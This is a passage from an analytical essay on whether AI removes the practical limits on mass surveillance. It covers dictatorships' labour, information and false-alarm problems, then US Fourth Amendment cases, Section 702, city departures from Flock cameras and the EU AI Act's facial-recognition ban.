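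Closely watching a known dissident takes even more people. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five to one person. Pei found 7.3 to 12.7 million people on the two main watchlists, less than 1 percent of the population. Giving each of them five watchers would take 36 to 64 million people, so the authorities can watch most of them only occasionally. Pei thinks that if an economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population to protest, they could overwhelm the system.

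Pei's sources may make labour look more important than it is. A county's informant numbers can appear in a yearbook, but the technical details of the software are secret, and he acknowledges that outsiders know little about how it works. Most of his evidence also comes from before governments could use language models to read messages cheaply.

Those models could take over much of what the informants do. Pei said in an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of the information from general informants concerns people the party regards as enemies. The rest describes what is going on in society, such as trouble that might be developing. Software that reads a town's messages could produce similar reports daily. Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition.

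Even with savings on staff, the whole system may be expensive. Cameras need constant cleaning in dusty cities, and local governments, which pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security costs, are short of money. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. That is about $140 per person, the same rate Bostrom allowed for monitoring everyone on Earth. The Chinese figure includes ordinary policing, but it shows that a government can sustain such spending for years.

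The people who act on the findings are harder to replace, though software can already do some of their work. During the pandemic, everyone in China had a health code on their phone, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*), so nobody had to follow the customers or arrest them at home.

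This works on people who need the state's permission to go somewhere, but it is much less useful against a crowd already in the street. In January 2026, millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces despite the cameras. Software may have helped to find the protesters, but the government relied on people to shoot them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

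AI has greatly reduced the number of people a government needs to watch its citizens, but the government still needs people who are willing to use force, which is the most important part of the labour limit. Amodei claims that powerful AI would free rulers from this dependence, but that would require machines that can control a crowd and will obey an order to kill. Until rulers have such machines, soldiers can refuse orders, as the Romanian army did when it changed sides in December 1989.

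### What frightened people hide

The Romanian revolution also showed how little a feared ruler may know. Nicolae Ceauşescu's secret police were among the most feared in Europe, yet he apparently had not realised how unpopular he was. On 21 December 1989, he spoke to a crowd in Bucharest that was supposed to cheer him. People began to jeer, and film of the speech shows his shock. Four days later, soldiers shot him and his wife.

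The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to tell him anything he might dislike, so the less he knows about what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (2001) argues that every dictator is therefore unsure how much support he has, and can't rely on repression alone.

Citizens are often just as badly informed about one another. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for saying in public what is safe instead of what one believes. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that this can make a government look unshakeable until a trivial event causes its support to collapse.

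For example, in a village of ten people, suppose one villager will protest alone. Two will join once they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only one person protests, and the village looks calm. Now suppose that, after a bad week, one of the two who were waiting for two protesters decides that one is enough. That makes two protesters, which brings out the next villager, and soon all ten are protesting. The day before, the village would have looked the same in either case.

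Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, model a regime so repressive that neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular the ruler is. He may therefore send out the police when there is no threat, or hold them back when there is one. But the opposition's ignorance protects him, because people who don't know how many others agree with them are less likely to rebel.

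AI might solve this problem for rulers but not for the opposition, though scholars disagree. The historian Yuval Harari predicted in 2018 that collecting all information in one place, a handicap for dictatorships in the 20th century, could become their decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI can instead undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". If officials falsify figures to protect their careers, software that learns from those figures will repeat the falsehoods. Democracies have biased data too, but their critics are freer to point out the mistakes.

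Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has tested part of this argument. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive posts, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Such a model learns from what people have written, so if fear stops them from writing something for years, the model may not recognise it when a crisis makes them bold enough to say it.

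Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training on more posts from China barely helped, because their writers had been censoring themselves. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could speak more freely, improved the model considerably, so censors in a dictatorship can benefit from free speech elsewhere.

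The experiment is good evidence about software that learns from censored posts what to delete, but weaker evidence about today's large language models, which were trained on enormous amounts of uncensored writing and don't need thousands of examples of each forbidden idea. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms and more computing power can't solve the problem by themselves. That must be true of opinions that leave no trace in the data, but most people leave traces of their opinions somewhere.

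A government can look for them in private messages, which the Chinese government can already access. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A government that can delete such a joke could instead leave it alone and count how many people tell it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, a 2021 survey of research, argues that China deliberately leaves its internet open enough to monitor what people say.

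People who know about this will start to censor their private messages as well. Behaviour is harder to fake, because few people can keep up a pretence in every record they leave. Someone who praises the government every day may still move savings abroad, switch off the leader's speeches after a minute, or search for how to emigrate.

Even so, a government can know who is unhappy without knowing who will rebel. In the village, the crucial fact was that one person would now join a single protester instead of waiting for two. That person may not have known this beforehand. An AI model could estimate it from how people behaved in earlier protests, but a repressive country has had few protests.

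The ruler also has to hear the answer and believe it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression makes this less likely. The more a dictator represses, the worse he would fare if he lost power, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they make worse decisions. The officials who commission an AI adviser have careers to protect, and they can have it trained to give welcome answers. The adviser could also absorb propaganda by accident. Yang and colleagues found that adding state-scripted Chinese news to a language model's training data changed its answers to political questions, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A minister who asks such a model whether the public is content may get an answer based on the government's own press releases.

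The information limit is therefore real today, particularly in a crisis, but it is weaker than the evidence from public posts suggests. Powerful AI with access to private records would probably let a ruler identify most of the people who dislike him. It would help less with sudden changes of mind, and it would not help a ruler who punishes whoever reports the findings to him.

### One guilty person in a hundred

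Searching a whole population for a few plotters produces a huge number of false alarms, even when the software is very accurate. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting against the government. Software that screens everyone flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

Suppose an AI system screens 100 million people, 10,000 of whom are plotters, and it correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 plotters, but it also flags 999,900 innocent people. The police then have a list of about a million names, and roughly one in a hundred is guilty. A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the police would miss more plotters.

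Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat’s calibration dilemma". They argue that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, which is a safe claim because no detector of future behaviour will be perfect. They also argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic, but this is too strong, since the police can run more than one check.

| Checks made | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
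|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 9,801 | 9,999 | 50% |
| Three, with unrelated errors | 9,703 | 100 | 99% |
| Two, but the second clears only half the innocent | 9,801 | 499,950 | 2% |

The second and third rows optimistically assume that each new check is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are unrelated to earlier ones. If a novelist has been reading about bombs, any model given only her searches will flag her, however many times the police run it. The last row is closer to this case. Clearing her requires a different kind of evidence, such as emails to her publisher.

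AI makes it much cheaper to look for such evidence. The agents that identified Hacker News users by searching the web cost at most $4 per attempt. At that price, a second check on the whole list would cost about $4 million. Human investigators spending 40 hours on each name would need 40 million hours.

These error rates are harder to verify, because the police rarely find out what a suspect would have done. A dictatorship's past cases are also poor training data, since its prisons hold plotters alongside people who annoyed an official or confessed under pressure. A model trained on these cases might become very good at predicting whom the police will arrest without being good at finding plotters.

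A ruler may not care much about that difference. The list in the example contains 1 percent of the population, and China's watchlists already cover almost as large a share of its people. The police can refuse passports to some of those listed and use software to watch the rest more closely, without having to imprison everyone. In Xinjiang, the authorities went much further and detained about two-thirds of the people their system listed in one week.

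Even this many false alarms may not stop people from being afraid to rebel. In the example, a plotter has a 99 percent chance of appearing on the list, and an innocent person has a 1 percent chance. Obeying is still much safer, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. It stops being safer only if the police choose people almost at random.

Detaining innocent people can endanger a ruler by making the public angry. If the police detained a million innocent people and each had ten close friends or relatives, up to ten million others would know that someone close to them had been detained for no reason. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this anger produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens control. Their main example is China's Covid policy. After nearly three years of lockdowns and arbitrary red health codes, protests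 broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

But people were protesting mainly because they couldn't leave their homes, which would have made them angry even if every code had been correct. The government also kept the surveillance and used it to find the protesters. The errors in Xinjiang in 2017 were far worse, but the government made no comparable retreat there, perhaps because most Chinese people didn't know anyone in the camps. False alarms seem to restrain a government most when they affect people whose support it needs.

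False alarms make it impractical for the AI of 2026 to pinpoint unknown plotters, but they don't prevent large-scale repression. More powerful AI could make repression more precise by investigating everyone flagged. That would spare many innocent people, but it would also give a government one less reason to hold back.

### Recording the rulers

A system that records everyone also records the people in charge, and it needs people to run it. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, microphones on a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150. This was the conversation behind the WeChat joke. Censors suppressed discussion of it in China, as Law recounts, but the clip spread quickly on foreign platforms they couldn't control.

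Stored data can do more damage than a stray microphone. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used Russian phone and travel records, some bought on the black market, to name secret police officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. The officers had left the same kinds of records as everyone else, and insiders were willing to sell the data. Officials who expect the same exposure have a selfish reason to oppose collecting so much.

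The exposure embarrassed the Russian government but did not weaken its control. The government imprisoned Navalny the following year, and he died in prison in 2024. A leak, like a citizen's video of a police officer, works only if someone with power acts on it.

Rulers can also exempt themselves from surveillance. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, senior members of the Inner Party can switch off their telescreens for a while, though Winston can't. A modern system could exclude a list of names from its searches. Only a few administrators would need to know about the list, but it would be worth stealing.

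Recordings of colleagues are often an advantage to the top leader. Pei thinks that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi's rule. He says that the party's denunciations of disgraced officials always begin with corruption and later add charges such as "recklessly discussing central government policy", which means that the official had opinions of his own. To make such a charge, the party needs to know what the official said in private. Software that listens to every official would continually supply material for purges.

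This could make officials cautious about building the system, but each of them would take a risk by objecting alone. The person who runs it is in a stronger position. Secret police chiefs have often frightened the leaders they served. Lavrenty Beria had run Stalin's secret police for years, and after Stalin died in 1953, Beria's colleagues arrested and shot him, partly because he knew too much about them.

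The risk of exposing the elite is probably the weakest of the limits on a secure dictator, but it matters more where several factions share power. Powerful AI could lower or raise this risk. It would need fewer administrators, so fewer people could sell the files. But a rival who took control of the model for one night could ask it for the worst secrets of everyone in the government.

### Hiding from the system

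Most surveillance technology is easier to avoid than people tend to think. People can cover their faces, leave their phones at home or speak in code. Encryption protects them better than any of these habits, however good the state's language model is. Pei thinks informants are harder to evade than machines because nobody knows which of their colleagues is one.

When people hide information from surveillance, governments usually find another way to get it. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* quotes a report in *The Atlantic* about some Uyghurs who buried phones that contained religious material. The police then made people install apps that searched their phones for forbidden content. Encrypting a message as it travels between phones doesn't protect it from software on the phone that displays it.

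Hiding can also attract attention. The police app in Xinjiang flagged people who avoided using their front door. In a city where almost everyone carries a phone, the few who leave theirs at home before a protest may be easier to pick out. Encryption avoids this problem when popular apps switch it on for everyone, because using it then doesn't make anyone stand out. A government that wants to read messages therefore has good reason to ban such apps instead of pursuing individual users.

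Coded language gives less protection than it might seem. Law is encouraged that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and euphemisms, and writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". But a code is politically useful only if thousands of strangers can understand it. If they can work it out from context, a good language model probably can too, soon after they do.

Everyone, including the police, understood the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022. The protests succeeded instead because the authorities were slow to decide what to do. Pei says that the protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that local authorities had to wait for instructions from Beijing. They lost the first 24 hours, which he considers the most important. Software that drafts a plan within minutes could shorten that delay.

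Evasion also makes it harder to change a government. A dissident can hide from the police by trusting almost nobody, but then people who might agree with her won't find her either. In Kuran's account, a revolution starts when people see that others are willing to join, so opponents who all hide successfully may never start one.

For now, skilled people can keep particular conversations and journeys secret, and encrypted apps partly protect millions of others. More capable AI would make mistakes more harmful, since it could combine a single careless message with years of other records. By itself, it wouldn't make properly encrypted messages readable, though it might break into the phones that hold them.

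### What ended totalitarian regimes

All five limits concern how well a government can watch its people. Bryan Caplan, an American economist, doubts that this ability decides how long a dictatorship lasts. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examines why the most extreme regimes of the 20th century ended and whether future ones could avoid the same fate. He uses "totalitarian" to mean governments that try to remake human nature, such as Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China under Mao Zedong.

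He argues that the regimes softened because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth, and that popular revolt explains little of the change. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and only defeat in war removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while both men were starving millions of people to death, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

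Caplan therefore sees succession as the main weakness. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live fairly normal lives after Mao. The Soviet Union collapsed largely because the party chose a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, instead of considering only hardliners.

New leaders changed course partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad and falls behind its rivals. Eventually one of them may become strong enough to overthrow it.

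Better surveillance removes few of these causes. Governments can use it to crush a revolt, but Caplan thinks totalitarian ones could already do that without telescreens. The later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He writes that surveillance technology is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because the real threat comes from secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras can't detect what they believe.

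AI weakens that last step. Caplan thought a regime might one day use brain scans to find the sceptics, and he treated this as a separate technology from surveillance. A model that has processed 30 years of an official's messages could also help find them, though less reliably than brain scans. Gorbachev later recalled that on the night before he became leader in March 1985, he and his wife talked in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors, where someone might be listening. He told her that the country couldn't go on living like this. Software might have classified him as a loyal party man if it had only the records of his public career, but it could have alerted his rivals if it also had a recording of that conversation.

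Gorbachev's colleagues would still have had to act on the warning. Caplan believes they failed to make holding power their highest priority, and better information wouldn't have changed their priorities. A dying dictator could use AI to choose a loyal heir, but the heir could change his mind once he controlled the system. Caplan argues that life extension would solve the succession problem more completely, since Stalin and Mao might still be in power if doctors could have kept them healthy. Xi and Putin, both 72 at the time, were recorded talking about living to 150.

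Surveillance doesn't prevent defeat in war either. It may even make a disastrous war more likely if frightened officials tell their leader only what he wants to hear. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

People in a closed country can also compare it with freer countries, as long as any exist. Censorship can hide the difference from most citizens, but officials who negotiate with foreigners will still notice it. Powerful AI might let a country isolate itself without falling behind, though. If it could develop new medicines and weapons with its own models, it would no longer need to expose its scientists and officials to the outside world.

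Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one was left. He made these guesses before modern AI, but the differences between them show how much his argument relied on people having another country to compare with their own. Caplan also warned that fear of catastrophe, Bostrom's reason for considering worldwide monitoring, could become the excuse for a world government. That government might then turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

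## Do voters, courts and laws stop it?

Voters and judges can make a democratic government stop surveillance, but they have little power over a dictator. In 2026, well over a hundred American cities and counties gave up surveillance cameras. Courts and legislatures have moved more slowly. Most of their rules date from when collecting data was the hard part of surveillance, so they restrict how officials obtain records much more than what software may do with those records.

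### Cities that gave up their cameras

Flock Safety's number-plate cameras let police search for a car across much of the United States. By the end of August 2026, the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Of these, 49 left before 2026 and 90 left in August 2026 alone. The cities' and counties' complaints included the cost, misuse of the system by officers, and data sharing between agencies.

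Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025, after state officials found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. The American Civil Liberties Union counted at least 55 departures from Flock in the year to July 2026 and also attributed them to concern about immigration officials, according to Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police let their contract expire that month but were still asking Flock for stronger data protections. They may therefore return to Flock.

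Ending a contract can be awkward. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist who lived there. The journalist, Feder (2026), writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month later the company still wouldn't say when it would collect its equipment, and that the police chief unplugged the cameras. Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled in October, and its council planned a debate two weeks later on rules for any future surveillance technology. The vice-mayor said this did not mean switching to another supplier, according to Belmore (2026), in *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*.

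Flock says that about ten new cities joined in 2026 for each one that didn't renew, but it hasn't published the number. Using Secure Justice's count of departures, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a third of the roughly 5,000 communities that Flock says use its products. The two probably count departures differently, since Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, a spreadsheet that volunteers help to maintain, includes suspensions and some institutions that aren't cities. Still, 214 departures in five years is small next to 5,000 customers, so the network probably grew over the year.

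A city that leaves the shared search removes its own cameras from it, but its residents still pass other cameras when they drive to the next town. Local votes therefore protect residents fully only if most neighbouring towns vote the same way.

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, also faced public anger. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Flock that would let police ask Ring owners near a crime for their footage. In February 2026 it showed a Super Bowl advertisement in which a neighbourhood's cameras are used to search for a lost dog, and many viewers pointed out that the same cameras could be used to search for a person. Days later the two companies cancelled the partnership before it had begun operating, saying it would have taken more time and money than they expected.

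In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 46 percent of American adults thought that widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, and only 27 percent thought it would be bad. In the same survey, 69 percent thought it would probably let the police track everyone's location at all times, so at least 15 percent expected this tracking and still thought the technology would be good for society. These results do not support the view that most Americans oppose surveillance by AI, which is roughly what Hajar Hammado of the campaign group Demand Progress concludes from the outcry over Flock in the group's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

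### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". In most criminal investigations, police therefore need a warrant from a judge, who must be satisfied that the search will probably turn up evidence. But this rule applies only to searches, and a good deal of surveillance has never legally counted as one.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) traces how the definition of a search developed. Early courts asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone booth, the Supreme Court held that officers also carry out a search when they invade privacy that a person reasonably expects.

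Later rulings left two large gaps in that protection. In *Knotts* (1983), police had hidden a radio beeper in a container and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on a public road. In two cases from the 1970s, it held that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a business, such as cheques they write or telephone numbers they dial. Taken literally, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would let the government read anything that people store with a technology company.

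*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed both gaps. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. The records logged his phone about 101 times a day and placed it only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The court still ruled five to four that obtaining them was a search.

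It reasoned partly that a week of sightings reveals much more about someone's life than a single one does. The phone company also holds such records on everybody, so police can trace the past movements of a person nobody suspected at the time.

The court's other argument was about cost. Before computers, following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect not to be followed. The majority thought people should keep that expectation despite new technology, in effect giving legal protection to a privacy that had once depended on a shortage of police officers. The same argument could apply to AI that reads messages or watches video, since doing either to everyone was also once too expensive.

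### Two hours of a phone's movements

*Carpenter* left open whether police could look at less than a week of records without a warrant. *Chatrie* settled that on 29 June 2026.

The case began when a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to search its location records for every phone that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the theft. Google first gave them 19 sets of movements without names. Police got more detail on nine of them, and then the names for three, one of which was Okello Chatrie. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

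The government argued that it did not need a warrant because two hours of movements were too little to matter and Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Kagan wrote that even one trip can reveal something private, such as a visit to an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. More importantly, she wrote, the danger came from the size of the database, however little of it an officer looked at. A government with access to it has "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities".

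The ruling may have little effect in Chatrie's own case. The lower courts still have to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, pointed out that Chatrie will probably stay convicted because courts generally allow evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google moved location records onto users' own phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests, but many other apps collect locations. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it keeps location data.

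Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the police had originally asked for more data and account information on all 19 phones, and that they shortened the list only because Google insisted. The warrant itself would not have stopped them from getting everything they had asked for.

The decision also leaves the law on much street surveillance unsettled. Kagan distinguished the beeper case partly because the police there had followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into its owner's home. Number-plate readers, drones and face recognition cameras mostly watch public places. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it would make no sense to require a warrant to track people inside a church but let the government freely record everyone who walks in and out. They may be right, but the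 Supreme Court has not said so, and it has not said when police may ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular search or asked an AI a particular question.

### Buying what a warrant would have covered

A police officer now needs a warrant to demand two hours of someone's location history, but federal agencies still buy location records on huge numbers of people without one. The buyers have included the FBI, the IRS, and the immigration and border agencies, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. Private groups can buy the records too, and abortion opponents have used such data to target clinic visitors.

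Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the government buying location data without a warrant to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key instead of asking a judge for permission to search a flat. Resch repeats the comparison in *Surveillance for Sale*. It is persuasive about the tenant, who never agreed to the search. It is weaker about the landlord, because landlords don't normally sell keys to strangers, while brokers sell location data to almost anyone who pays. The government can therefore ask why it should be the only customer that needs a warrant. One answer is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

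*End-Running Warrants*, an article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, accepts that people reasonably expect privacy in these records but argues that the Fourth Amendment doesn't prevent the government from buying them, because buying something on the open market isn't an exercise of government power in the constitutional sense. Laperruque and Ringrose reply that after *Chatrie* it makes little sense for protection to depend on whether the government paid.

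Courts are unlikely to settle this soon. Agencies rarely reveal which purchases led them to a suspect, so few defendants know they have anything to challenge. The warrant in *Chatrie* was more than seven years old when the Supreme Court ruled on it. *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*, a *Texas Law Review* article that takes its title from the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, concludes that Congress will have to act instead.

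In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have made agencies get a court order for data they now buy. The Senate never voted on it. In November 2026 campaigners were still asking Congress to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order.

### A law that lapsed while the collection continued

Congress has also spent years arguing over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008, Section 702 has let the NSA and other agencies order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, but agencies don't need its permission for each person they target. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

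When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. It counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

A federal trial court has ruled that these searches need a warrant unless an established exception applies. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is now on appeal. The ruling is especially relevant to AI because it restricts what the government does with messages it already holds, while most Fourth Amendment cases are about how the government got the information.

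Even a warrant rule could miss a lot if it covered only searches for an American's name or phone number. An analyst might ask a language model to summarise everything a foreign target discussed last year. The summary could include what several Americans said, even though nobody had searched for them.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after attempts to renew it failed, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The collection didn't stop, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets such approvals remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, calculates that this one expires in March 2027. After that, agencies would generally have to show a judge why they suspected each target of being a foreign power or working for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two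 senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, which helps explain why few in Congress want to end it. One bill would renew it unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement.

The dispute crosses party lines. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and privacy campaigners expected the new members to be more sympathetic. But Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two leading Democrats on intelligence matters, wanted to renew the law before those members took their seats, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Campaigners feared that the renewal would be added to the annual defence bill,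 which Congress has to pass, and so avoid a separate vote. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

None of these proposals would require a warrant to search the messages of people who are neither Americans nor in the United States.

### Every conversation on every street corner

Amodei thought the Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't stop the US government from recording every conversation in public places and having AI transcribe them.

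The argument for his view is that people who talk in the street know that others may overhear them, just as the driver in *Knotts* knew that others could see his car. A police officer who happens to be standing at a bus stop doesn't need a warrant to listen.

But no passer-by hears everything a person says in public for a year, and until recently no police force could have listened to it all. *Carpenter* rests on this reasoning, and *Chatrie*, which came five months after Amodei's essay, strengthens it. If a database of phone locations is a virtual panopticon, a searchable archive of the whole country's conversations surely is too.

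One appeals court has already applied similar reasoning to public places. Baltimore had hired aeroplanes to photograph most of the city every second in daylight, so that police could trace the movements of anyone near a crime before and after it. People appeared only as dots in the photographs. In 2021 the court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that looking through those records was a search and that the programme was unconstitutional.

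A court that wanted to allow the microphones could still rely on Kagan's remark about public roads. It would also have to consider the federal wiretap law of 1968, which protects spoken conversations when the speakers can reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting them. The law would probably cover two people whispering on an empty street, but perhaps not people chatting loudly in a queue. The government might weaken this protection by putting up signs saying it was listening.

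Amodei's "probably" was therefore reasonable when he wrote it, but now looks a little too pessimistic. Still, a constitutional right that takes seven years to enforce would offer limited protection against a system that could be running nationwide in one or two.

### Does existing law already forbid it?

Some people think American law is already adequate. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the policy analyst John Peluso argues that an American version of China's system isn't imminent, because existing laws would prohibit it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department's own policies are enough to prevent a regulatory vacuum.

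Amodei disagrees. In a statement during Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, he wrote that where such surveillance is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

They are partly talking about different activities, as a list of methods makes clear.

| What the government does to people in the United States | Does it need a warrant in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Tap a telephone call in a criminal investigation | Yes |
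| Demand phone location history, for any length of time | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Buy the same location history from a broker | Agencies say no, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled |
| Record faces or number plates in the street | Usually not |
| Search Section 702 data for an American's messages | One trial court says yes, but the case is on appeal |
| Use AI to combine records it already holds lawfully | Usually not |

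Peluso is right about the cases at the top of the table. A president who ordered phone companies to hand over every American's calls would be breaking the law, and the companies could go to court. But Amodei is right about the cases at the bottom, where officials could buy location records, combine them with street camera footage and government files, and use a model to identify which people in a city attend protests. It isn't clear that they would need a judge's approval at any stage.

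Peluso more or less concedes this. His example is a national register of gun owners, which many Americans regard as a violation of their rights. AI could compile one from purchased data, without anyone having to ask whether the older methods of making a register were legal. He wants Congress to reconsider existing laws with AI in mind. Horowitz's reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a department can rewrite its own policies.

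The law forbids many of the methods a government would have needed for mass surveillance in 1990, but fewer of the ones it would choose today. Much of the old protection came from practical limits and was never written into law. Nobody banned the government from reading records it had bought about the whole country, because nobody could have read them all.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union has banned some uses of AI outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids police to use live facial recognition, or any other system that identifies people at a distance by their bodies in real time, in places open to the public. There are three exceptions:

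- searching for particular missing people, or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and ask within 24 hours. They must also be looking for particular people. And police can't use the exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing them to. The Metropolitan Police's vans, with their watchlists of about 18,000 people, would be hard to fit within these rules.

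Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It forbids using only someone's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime. It also forbids using AI to read people's emotions at work or school, with narrow exceptions.

Hungary was the early test of the ban on live recognition. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police prohibit Budapest's Pride march and use face recognition to identify anyone who attended, who could then be fined up to about 500 euros. Attending a banned march is far too minor an offence to qualify for the ban's exceptions. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute for matching, so the government could argue that its system wasn't live. Civil liberties groups answered that the AI Act's definition of live recognition includes systems with a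 short delay, precisely to stop governments from avoiding the ban this way.

On 28 June 2025 more than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than Article 5 did. The AI Act relies mainly on national authorities for enforcement, which is a weakness when the government is suspected of breaking the law.

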